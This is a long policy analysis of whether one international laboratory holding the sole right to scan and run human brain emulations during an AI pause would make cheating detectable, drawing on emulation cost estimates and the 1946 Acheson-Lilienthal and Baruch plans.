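# One international laboratory for all human brain emulation: would it make a ban on rival work verifiable?

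## What would a single international emulation laboratory be?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce a brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would. A human emulation is made from a scan of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one, and most forecasts put the first one decades away. Emulation matters to AI policy because some people who want a long international pause on developing more capable AI also hope that human emulations could be developed safely during it. The pause would need a rule about where emulation work may happen.

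A single international emulation laboratory would be a multinational body, on one site, with the sole right to scan human brains for emulation and run the resulting emulations. The main alternative is a system of licensed laboratories, national or private, that do this work under international inspection. Nobody seems to have published a full design for the single laboratory, so any assessment has to draw on work on brain emulation, proposals for joint AI projects and the history of arms control, most of which had other purposes.

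### Scan, learn the rules, run

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a system's outputs through the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the outputs. At minimum, it requires an emulation to cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the contacts where one neuron signals to another), distinguish types of cell and work at the speed at which neurons fire. This definition leaves much of the level of detail unspecified, so a treaty would have to specify it.

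The work begins with a scan. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, then either cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and image them with electron microscopes, or swell the tissue in a gel until optical microscopes can resolve the synapses. Software traces each nerve fibre through the images, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a complete wiring diagram called a connectome. The procedure destroys the brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, considers it unlikely that a living brain could ever be scanned. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, so a scan would be an industrial operation costing billions of dollars. The final output is the emulation file, the stored data from which a human emulation can run. It would be hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the raw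 images.

Running an emulation from a wiring diagram also requires knowing how a neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with use, which the memo's author calls functionalization. The biophysics of the response over milliseconds is well established. Scientists know much less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, or how they grow and vanish over days and weeks, and those changes are what let a brain learn. A model without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. Part of the difficulty is that imaging at this resolution destroys the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse again days later. Rough approximations of these changes may not be enough. Antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect these processes and alter mood, memory or thinking, and the memo's author infers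 that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would resemble its original on a long course of some drug.

The last step is to run the model. Computers load the file and apply the rules to update every neuron in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. The memo's central estimate is that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia chips often used as a yardstick for AI computing, mostly to hold the synapses in memory.

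A scan is made of one brain in one place, and an emulation runs in a data centre, but the rules by which neurons change are knowledge about brains in general. Most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so learning the rules looks more like a task the whole field has to do only once. It seems to follow, though this inference is not in the memo, that a monopoly on scanning and running human brains would leave much of the science uncontrolled. Biologists elsewhere could go on working out the rules from cultured cells and mice, and publishing them.

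The fruit fly best shows how much of a brain's working can be reproduced from a map of its connections. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself, turns towards a smell and eats, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates the parts of such models that come from measurements of the fly's brain from the parts that people add. In the model that Philip Shiu, Kristin Scott and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024, the map supplied only which neurons connect and by how many contacts. Software had predicted the chemical type of each synapse from the images. The researchers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Even so, when they switched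 on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a real fly does when it meets something sweet. Tests on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions about other cells and contradicted others.

No animal larger than a fly has had its whole brain mapped. Biologists have had the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, for nearly four decades, but the most advanced model reproduces only basic movement and cannot learn. Two complete fly maps now exist. One, finished in 2024, covers a female's brain of 139,255 neurons, and the other, described in Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*, covers a male's brain and nerve cord. The male map, with over 166,000 neurons, appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, and within days a developer had connected it to the video game Doom. The project's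 developers chose which cells would count as "shoot", according to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. No whole-brain map of a mouse exists; the largest piece mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

Computing power is not the obstacle to human emulation. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons at about 1/120 of real speed, but they had no synaptic map of any human brain to follow. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Maximilian Schons, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, guesses the late 2040s if emulating a small brain works first, but says he could be off by another 20 to 50 years.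 A survey by Zanichelli and colleagues counts fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation. Shiu, one of the survey's authors, holds equity in Eon.

### Why anyone would want emulation during a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes in detail how a pause might work. The institute regards AI far beyond human ability as a probable cause of human extinction. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training AI systems above a set amount of computation, track AI chips and restrict some research, potentially for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a shorter pause, in which the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. No such agreement was in force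 as of October 2026, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not exist.

Advocates of emulation under a pause hope that a human emulation would have human values because it would be a human mind. They would copy a few trusted people and have the copies work on making AI safe, gradually enhance an emulation into a superintelligence, or study one as a working example of human values. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a finished human emulation might raise its own intelligence and then prevent AI from killing everyone.

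The 2026 memo is the most careful statement of the opposite view. It estimates that running an emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour, against $200 for a senior professional. Even if the emulation ran at perhaps five times human speed, the same work would cost at least 40 times as much. The person scanned would have to die, and might come back "effectively drunk or insane". Enhancing an emulation would be a far larger intervention than any drug, and the effects would probably be harder to interpret than changes to a synthetic system. Nor is an emulation needed as a specimen of human values, because language models already contain a rich model of them and living people can answer questions. The cost figures are rough, and the memo's author had help with them from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for emulated labour to look cheap.

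The memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at roughly human level across the board) within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, well before human emulation, unless there is a moratorium. Emulation could therefore matter only if there is a moratorium and emulations turn out to be useful. The memo puts the chance of both at about 1%. It multiplies a 10% chance that copies of trusted people offer some safety benefit not available more cheaply by a 10% chance that, if they do, geopolitics permits a moratorium. Both numbers are guesses, and the author calls the calculation "deliberately very stylized". But anyone asking where emulation should happen during a moratorium has already assumed the moratorium. If the two chances are independent, that leaves the 10% chance of usefulness, which is low but not low enough to settle the matter.

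If we assume a pause, the memo's timetable also no longer holds, which is bad news for advocates. In the memo's estimate, human emulation could follow AGI by a year or so, because AGI would do the thinking and only the chemistry and microscopy would take time. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research. A laboratory under their agreement would lack that help, so the slow forecasts would apply again. More money would speed up the work, but by an unknown amount. On Schons's dates, a pause that ended in 2040 would be over before the first human emulation existed. A single laboratory would then have to survive perhaps two decades of elections, budgets and quarrels among its members before it produced one.

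The laboratory could also speed up AI by accident. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, since partial knowledge of the brain is easier to turn into better AI than into an emulation. A reply on LessWrong mostly agrees but makes an exception for whole-brain connectomics. The memo's author thinks the effect is trivial, estimating that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. But that estimate is for a world in which AI companies are working at full speed and neuroscience adds little, so it is less informative about a pause in AI development. The verification that Scher and colleagues propose depends on frontier AI needing thousands of chips, and they concede that their agreement would not withstand a different method that needed far fewer. A laboratory studying how brains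 learn might discover such a method.

### What "one laboratory" bundles together

The idea of "one laboratory" combines three separate decisions: to grant an exclusive right, to have a single owner and to use a single physical site. An exclusive right makes an activity illegal, whatever its purpose, for everyone except one named body. A single owner is one body that holds the buildings, machines and data.

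An exclusive legal right, a single owner and a single site can each exist without the other two. A treaty could give one agency the exclusive right to emulate human brains and let it commission the work from institutes in ten countries, which would keep their own buildings and equipment. One multinational body could own laboratories on three continents while others remained legally free to compete with it. Several governments could run separate laboratories on the same guarded campus, with no ban on similar work elsewhere.

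Keeping them apart matters because they bear on verification differently. An exclusive right affects what inspectors may treat as proof of a violation. The number of sites affects how many places they have to watch, and ownership affects who answers for the staff and the emulation files. Four designs cover most of the ground:

| Design | Who may do the work | Declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| One owner on one site | One multinational body | One |
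| One owner on several sites | One multinational body | A few, in different countries |
| One approved site per country | One body in each participating country | At most one per country |
| Many licensed laboratories | Any national or private laboratory with a licence | No fixed number |

The single laboratory has one owner and one site. The option with one owner and several sites is closest to the American plan of 1946 for an international atomic authority. If each country has one approved site, each government grants a monopoly at home, but no body holds an exclusive right worldwide. Present practice is less centralised than any option in the table. Asimov Press describes emulation research as siloed across decentralised academic labs.

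### CERN and the Manhattan Project

Proposals for joint technical projects tend to cite one of two precedents. The first is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. It is a treaty organisation with many member states, and it publishes its results. It has a single owner and a main site but no exclusive right to build particle accelerators, and other countries freely build their own.

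Proposals use the CERN name loosely. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the European think tank CFG, proposes a laboratory that member countries would ultimately control, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. The laboratory would combine in-house teams with programmes run through universities and companies, so much of the work would happen elsewhere. Its first members would be EU and EEA states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. That membership may suit a project meant to make Europe competitive, but for a laboratory under the pause it would leave out the United States and China, the two governments on which Scher and colleagues' agreement depends.

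The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was secret and belonged to one country, the United States, which had British and Canadian help. It was spread across many sites, though people often picture it as Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons. The project enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and university groups in Chicago, Berkeley and elsewhere did much of the research.

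An emulation laboratory would fit neither model well. It would need CERN's broad membership, or the states left out would have little reason to respect its monopoly. It would also need some of the Manhattan Project's secrecy, because a stolen emulation file might let the thief run a copy of a person. The work might also be split between sites, as the bomb project was, because scanning needs a wet laboratory on the scale of a large factory and running an emulation needs a data centre with enough electricity. Putting both on one site would be a political choice, made to help the inspectors.

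### Checking declared sites and finding hidden ones

Verifying an emulation agreement means finding out whether the parties are keeping it. Inspectors would have to check declared sites for diversion, the forbidden use of people, data or equipment at a lawful site. For example, a technician might copy an emulation file, or a night shift might run an emulation that nobody approved. Somebody would also have to look for undeclared sites, which are facilities that do regulated work hidden from inspectors.

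The methods have little in common, as Scher and colleagues' plan for AI chips illustrates. For chips in known places, they want inspectors with continuing physical access who can tell permitted uses from forbidden training. For hidden chips, they rely on supply-chain records, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect place on demand. They reject a scheme in which owners merely volunteer their chips for monitoring, because the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding some.

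For emulation, this suggests that checking for diversion would get easier with fewer declared sites, and if there were only one, inspectors could live there. But the search for undeclared sites would still cover the whole world under all four designs. Closing the other lawful laboratories might even leave more unemployed specialists and spare microscopes available to a hidden project. A single laboratory would make the search easier only if it made a hidden site easier to recognise. Any such gain would come from the exclusive right, which one owner with several sites would also have. How hard the search is would also depend heavily on how much ordinary neuroscience continued outside the laboratory, because a team mapping mouse brains would use many of the same machines as a team scanning a human brain.

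## How much of a human emulation project could inspectors see?

Investigators could find a hidden laboratory only through what it buys, hires, builds and consumes. Those needs vary enormously between stages of human emulation. Imaging a brain would take thousands of instruments, while research on how neurons learn might look like a drug company's screening programme.

Most of the figures below come from the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Much of the arithmetic is in its appendices, which Claude mostly wrote. Many of the memo's inputs come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the figures are right, though comparing them does catch errors in copying and multiplication.

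| For one human brain | The memo | Zanichelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | About 190,000 microscope-years | 300,000 microscope-years |
| Raw images | About 1 zettabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes (preprint); 1–1.4 (final version) |
| Memory to run the emulation | 1–3.5 petabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Operations per second to run it | 0.3–1 × 10¹⁸ | About 10 × 10¹⁸ |

A microscope-year is one microscope running continuously for a year. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes and a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes. Only the last row shows a serious disagreement, and it affects how many chips a hidden emulation would need.

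### Preparing the tissue

Tissue preparation is probably the easiest physical stage to hide. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres. In the memo's appendix, technicians prepare it for expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel, by cutting it into 1.2 million cubes a millimetre across. They embed each cube, soften it chemically, swell it in water, embed and swell it again, and stain it with antibodies. Each cube takes four or five days, nearly all of it waiting, and needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of a technician's time. The total is 2 to 3 million hours of work, so finishing within a year would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time workers.

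The appendix greatly overstates the size of the wet laboratory. It lists each swollen cube as 16 centimetres across, which would put 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel in process at any moment. A one-millimetre cube enlarged sixteenfold in each dimension is 16 millimetres across, so the correct volume is about 27 litres. Even the whole brain, fully swollen, would fill only 5 cubic metres. The trays and racks would take up far more room than the tissue.

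The labour estimate may be too low. Expansion protocols typically start from slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so each cube might have to be cut into 15 or 20 slices, which would mean more handling unless robots did it. An ordinary biology laboratory has all the equipment this work requires. Bulk orders for antibodies might be the best clue at this stage, but drug companies place those too.

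### Imaging it

Imaging makes the project large. The best electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, after allowing for downtime. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels ten nanometres across, so twenty such machines would need four years to image one at the faster rate, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, which gives the memo's figure of 190,000 microscope-years.

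Nobody has yet scanned the mouse brain, though the memo's author writes as if somebody had. The four years are a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues. At the slower recording rate, the human total doubles to 380,000 microscope-years. Their own human estimate, 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, falls in between at 300,000. The same preprint also suggests 40 to 50 microscopes over five years for a mouse, which would scale to at least 480,000 microscope-years for a person. This roughly threefold uncertainty hardly matters for verification, because a government that acquired 20,000 microscopes would be very unlikely to keep them secret. Each one costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus as much again for maintenance over three to five years, and only a handful of facilities in the world own several of the fastest ones.

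Expansion microscopy could need far fewer instruments than electron microscopy, but the estimate of 16,000 microscope-years is for a machine that doesn't exist yet. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used LICONN, an expansion method, to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours, sharply enough to trace the neurons. At that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, but its images are much too coarse for tracing every neuron. The memo's author assumes that engineers can combine the speed of one with the sharpness of the other, and divides 900,000 by 56 to get 16,000. The assumption is reasonable, since LICONN used a standard microscope not built for speed. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that nobody has tried expansion microscopy at anything near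 the scale of a human brain, and that uneven swelling and differences between batches remain unsolved.

The 16,000 microscope-years also cover only one pass over the tissue. Each pass can show four to six kinds of molecule, so if an emulation needed twenty, the laboratory might have to image everything four times, which would take 64,000 microscope-years.

At present prices of $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 ExA-SPIM microscopes would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. The memo's appendix estimates that a one-year scan would need 1,500 to 4,000 staff at its peak, including 500 to 2,000 people building the microscopes. Electricity use would be a weaker sign. If we assume that each instrument and its control computer would draw one or two kilowatts, the site would use 16 to 32 megawatts, as much as a moderately large data centre.

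Finding a human brain on the premises would also be weak evidence of an emulation project. The SYNAPSE collaboration, which links about ten synchrotrons (large X-ray sources), openly plans to map a whole human brain at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. An inspector would have to look at the images or the microscope settings to tell such a project from a scan for emulation.

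### Storing and tracing the images

The images need their own data centre. A brain of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres contains 1 to 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels at ten nanometres. The preprint and final version of *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* differ by a factor of two on how much data there would be, probably because the preprint allows two bytes per voxel, while the final figures fit one byte. The project's page dates the preprint to October 2025 and the final version to January 2026, so the lower figure is newer.

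Uncompressed images of one brain would occupy a noticeable share of the world's digital storage, which was about 16 zettabytes in 2025, but nobody would store them uncompressed. Software can already shrink electron-microscope images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons. Similar compression would leave 8 to 22 exabytes, enough to fill several hundred thousand 30-terabyte drives. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a one-year scan would produce 600 terabits a second before compression and about 5 after it, which is manageable if the computers stand beside the microscopes. Most of the data would never cross a public network, so an outsider monitoring the site's internet connection might see very little. The orders for drives would be harder to disguise, unless the operators traced each region and deleted its images as they went. Zanichelli and colleagues advise against deleting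 much from early scans, because nobody yet knows which details an emulation needs.

Tracing could be the most conspicuous stage or nearly invisible, depending on how much of it software can do. In the largest human sample so far, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the software's mistakes on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain of 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google researchers described in 2025, reportedly makes such corrections 84 times faster. If that gain carried over to human tissue, the work would still take nearly 2 million person-years. Software would have to cut the labor by a further factor of about a thousand before a staff of two thousand could finish in a year.

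So a covert project has to wait for nearly perfect tracing software, and once that exists, inspectors will no longer have proofreaders to look for. Tracing software is a small, specialised kind of AI, so the negotiators of a pause would have to decide whether people could keep improving it.

Another way to cut the proofreading is to give each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, so that software can match up broken fragments. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, has done this with 18 proteins in a small piece of mouse brain. Viruses carry the genes for the proteins into the neurons, but the best virus given through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The person would need this treatment while still alive, so the project would have a clinical stage, with doctors and a patient, that investigators might notice.

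### Hiding a scan

A government that wanted to scan one person secretly, using the fast expansion microscopes that the memo assumes, could run 16,000 of them for one year or 1,600 for ten. World production of comparable research microscopes is a few hundred a year, according to the memo's appendix. At 400 a year, the one-year plan would take forty years of world output and the ten-year plan would take four, so neither order could go through ordinary suppliers without attracting attention.

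The government would therefore have to build its own, which would not be especially difficult. An ExA-SPIM microscope consists of a laser, some optics, a camera and a moving stage, and according to the appendix, the constraint is the supply of components rather than assembly. Investigators would do better to track bulk orders for scientific cameras and lenses than orders for finished microscopes. The production figure is also uncertain, because the appendix gives no source for it. If factories make several thousand microscopes a year, the slow plan would stand out much less.

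Spreading the scan over ten years would also reduce the tissue staff from between 1,000 and 2,000 people at a time to between 100 and 200, and images would arrive at a tenth of the rate. This report assumes that each instrument needs four square metres, so 1,600 would fit into a building about the size of a football pitch, and 16,000 would need ten such buildings. An intelligence service would probably notice the larger plant, but it might well miss the smaller one if the building stood on an existing industrial estate and the staff kept the project secret for a decade.

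A secret team might have to stay hidden for longer, because its first scan could fail. According to the memo, a team might discover only after the scan, with the brain already destroyed, that it had missed an important molecule. Any sensible team would practise on mice. Scanning a mouse brain with the same fast microscopes would take about seven microscope-years, so a lawful mouse laboratory might own ten or twenty of them, while a human project would need thousands. For now, that difference in scale is the best physical evidence an inspector could hope for. What an oversized site would prove in law depends on how the agreement defines the offence.

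Investigators could also watch people. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 5,000 people worldwide work on anything close to emulation, even counting overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. An intelligence service could keep track of that many people, and would notice if fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. Most of a project's workforce would be technicians who aren't on the list, but it would still need experts to design the process.

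### Learning the rules

The research on how neurons respond and change is much harder to spot. In one method described in the memo's appendix, researchers grow human neurons in plastic plates for one to three months, stimulate them, fix them chemically at a chosen moment and measure what has changed. Each measurement costs $30 to $100. A million of them would take about 60 microscopes, five automated cell-culture systems and $100 million. From outside, the laboratory would look much like one that tests drugs.

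Nobody knows whether a million measurements would be enough. If the rules depend heavily on context, so that the same type of neuron behaves differently beside different neighbours, the project might need 100 million. The appendix estimates that this would take 6,000 microscopes and cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which would make the work conspicuous again. But a hundred universities could divide the work and do it openly for ordinary medical reasons, and a covert project would only have to read their results.

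Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse instead of growing cells. This would leave no biological trace but would take a great deal of computing. If current methods were converted to run on AI chips, a single simulated measurement might take 10,000 to a million chip-hours. At the low end, ten thousand measurements would occupy more than 11,000 H100s for a year. For now, anyone counting chips could detect a project that used simulation to hide from laboratory inspectors.

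Theoretical work requires only ordinary computers, and emulating small animals requires little more. A single modern AI chip can run a model of a whole fly's brain. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, estimates that a simple model of a mouse's brain would run on about 20 chips. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, estimates that a full emulation project for an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments could ask researchers to register such work, but there would be few physical signs of unregistered projects.

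### Running the emulation

The memo's range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for one emulation assumes that the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Without that shortcut, a model with five electrically linked segments per neuron would update every synapse 10,000 times a second. That takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 209,000 H100s, and moving the data in and out of memory could push the total to between 400,000 and a million. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so nearly all those updates change nothing, and skipping them greatly reduces the arithmetic. The chip count then depends on the 1 to 3.5 petabytes that must stay in fast memory, which at 80 gigabytes per chip gives the memo's range.

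The memory figure agrees with the one in the final survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. Their figure for arithmetic, about 10¹⁹ operations a second, does not assume the shortcut and would require about 150,000 H100s. According to the memo's appendix, published tests of the shortcut cover only networks small enough for one chip. Schons also arrives at 20,000 chips, the memo's central estimate, but for the simplest possible model of each neuron, which should take much less computation to run. The agreement is therefore a coincidence and does not support the memo's estimate. The true number of chips could easily be several times higher.

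A higher chip count would help inspectors, though perhaps not by much. The memo forecasts from factory capacity that the world's stock will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. Twenty thousand H100s would be 0.05% of that, and even 150,000 would be less than 0.4%. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 would use up to 14 megawatts before cooling, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. At $2 per chip-hour, running one emulation on 20,000 chips for a year would cost about $350 million, which a government could hide in a larger computing budget.

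A slow emulation might not need AI chips at all. Japanese researchers have simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-scale cerebellum on the K computer, a retired supercomputer built from conventional processors. The simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. At that speed an emulated person would take 19 months to live through a day, which is too slow for useful work but might be enough to check that a scan had succeeded. Rules that cover only AI chips would miss a test of this kind.

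### After the first scan

Until somebody has scanned a human brain, anyone who wants an emulation must first assemble the microscopes to scan one. Once a scan exists, anyone who obtains a copy of the file can skip that stage. The wiring alone would take about 2 petabytes, at roughly 100 bits per synapse, and a file that also recorded each synapse's learning state would take 3 to 5 petabytes. A 4-petabyte file fits on about 130 drives of 30 terabytes each, which would fill two or three shelves of a server rack and fit in the back of a car. Copying the file over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take less than four days.

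From then on, control depends on guarding the copies and watching computers. Anyone with the file would need the program that applies the neuron rules and enough chips to run it, but no tissue, antibodies or warehouse of instruments. Inspectors could correctly count every microscope in the world and still miss the violation. They also couldn't confirm that every unauthorised copy was gone, because 130 drives in a cupboard give off no signal. The risk that an insider or the host government takes a copy is a problem of security at the laboratory. Microscopes would matter again only if somebody wanted to emulate a different person.

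Compression could make even the computers running an emulation harder to detect. Most synapses are weak, and the memo's appendix suggests that deleting the weakest 50 to 90% might cut memory between twofold and tenfold. Distillation is more radical: engineers train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. One well-known estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's cognitive work is 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 15 H100s could supply that, and no plausible inspection regime would find 15 chips. The memo's author expects distillation to reproduce a few seconds of a person's behaviour with fairly little computing, but doubts that it would capture how someone's beliefs develop over months. A distilled copy might therefore do useful work without being a faithful emulation, and a treaty that defined emulation strictly could fail to cover it.

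### Faster microscopes

Better imaging would make the first scan easier to hide too. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* reports that neuroscientists' capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If imaging improves at that rate, a scan that takes 16,000 microscope-years now would take 3,200 after ten years and 640 after twenty. By the late 2040s, when Schons guesses that the first human emulation might arrive, 64 instruments, few enough to fit on one floor of a university building, could scan a brain in ten years.

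Costs may be falling faster than that. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, now thinks it could be done for $100 million in about five years. His projection relies on three recent techniques working together at scale. The long-term fall in costs is better established. Tracing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The summary of the survey projects about $1 by 2030, which would put a human map at nearly $100 billion.

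The memo's $4 billion for expansion microscopes is under five cents a neuron for the instruments alone, so it already assumes a good deal of progress beyond that. Schons expects the total cost of the first human emulation to be tens of billions of dollars, but says he could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For the next decade or so, the high cost probably protects a pause better than inspectors could. Cost could not be relied on to protect a pause meant to last several decades, and any limit on the number of microscopes at a site would have to fall as the instruments got faster.

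## Does an exclusive right make cheating easier to detect?

If only one international body may scan human brains, anyone else's scanning hall is a violation in itself. Under a treaty that forbids only the misuse of brain scans, inspectors who find a hall full of unexplained microscopes have to find out what the owners intend. The idea of an exclusive right dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and its government knew that the monopoly would not last.

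Early in 1946 the State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency with the sole right to mine uranium and make the material for bombs. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

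### The red light

A country that wants nuclear electricity does mostly the same things as one that wants bombs. Both mine uranium, refine it and run plants that could supply either purpose. If a treaty banned bombs but let every country have its own plants, inspectors could see that a reactor made plutonium, but they would also need to know where the plutonium would go, perhaps years later. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cites an estimate that guarding against diversion at a single national enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check instruments and accounts, question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. According to the report, able people would probably not take such dreary jobs. The report also predicts that distrust would grow, because a government that distrusted its neighbour's reactor would have a reason to start secret work of its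 own.

If only the international agency may do the dangerous work, anyone else's uranium mine or plutonium-producing reactor is illegal, whatever its purpose. The board called such an operation a "red light". Inspectors would only have to find it, which the board thought far easier than working out whether a lawful plant was breaking the rules. The warning would also come early, because a government would break the treaty as soon as it opened the mine, and other countries would have time to respond before it had a bomb.

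The board also thought that if the same people ran and guarded the plants, they could choose designs that made misuse easy to spot. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the example of leaving an ore deposit unmined because its output would be hard to audit. An international emulation laboratory could plan its scanning hall and computers in the same way. Licensed laboratories could too, if the treaty required an approved layout for a licence.

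### Inspectors who know the work

The board's second argument was that an agency that did nothing but police other people would soon fall behind the people it policed, because inspectors cannot look for a device whose principle they have never heard of. It also thought good scientists would not join such an agency or stay in it. The board therefore wanted the agency to do its own research, even on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, for example, were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The board thought this would probably always be true of such plants, but warned in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges later did the same job in much smaller plants with much less electricity.

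This argument applies well to emulation. If the number of microscopes needed for a scan falls fivefold every decade, inspectors who have never run a scan might still be looking for thousands of microscopes when a few dozen would be enough. People who had built a scanning line would know which components to watch and which shortcuts a secret team might take.

But inspectors can acquire that skill without a monopoly. An international agency could run one laboratory, learn the work there and inspect several others. A monopoly might make the agency's staff less competent. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the board wanted most atomic research to stay open to universities and companies, partly so that the agency's experts would keep meeting outsiders and avoid "bureaucratic inbreeding". If nobody outside the single laboratory knew how to scan a human brain, its staff would have few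 people to learn from, and governments would have few people able to check what the staff told them.

### The Baruch Plan

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the international agency and its control of dangerous work, and mainly added punishment for violations. The Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, passed on Baruch's list of violations in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. They included possessing a bomb, seizing one of the agency's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch wanted the penalties to be swift and certain, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Delegates privately called this "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

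Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up a system of control. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The American plan would have sent the agency's surveyors into the Soviet Union early on, while the United States still had its bombs and factories. In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union vetoed the commission's work in the Security Council in 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the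 talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable.

Nobody ever tried the red light, because the plan failed over punishment, timing and mistrust. That failure is little evidence about whether an exclusive right would have made secret plants easier to detect. It does suggest that detecting an obvious violation is of limited use if the most powerful countries can't agree on how to respond. The United States and China would have the same problem under the pause, however many laboratories there were.

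### What a closed register could do

Baruch's list makes it a crime to run a dangerous project without a licence, which is a simpler rule than international ownership. Inspectors who find an unlicensed project then don't have to establish its purpose. A treaty on emulation could list every laboratory that may scan human brains or run human emulations, and forbid the work everywhere else. Work at an unlisted site would be as clear a sign of cheating with four licensed laboratories as with one.

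The 1946 board compared its agency with a system in which every government could develop atomic energy freely and merely promised not to make bombs. That system is much weaker than a closed register. The board's objections to it are strong, but most of them concern the freedom to build plants anywhere, which a closed register would remove. Beyond a register, an exclusive right would add a ban on national sites, less cover for a secret project and fewer arguments about purpose. The board also wanted to end national operation and arguments about purpose, but it was comparing its agency with free national development rather than a closed register. Nobody seems to have compared an exclusive right with a register for emulation.

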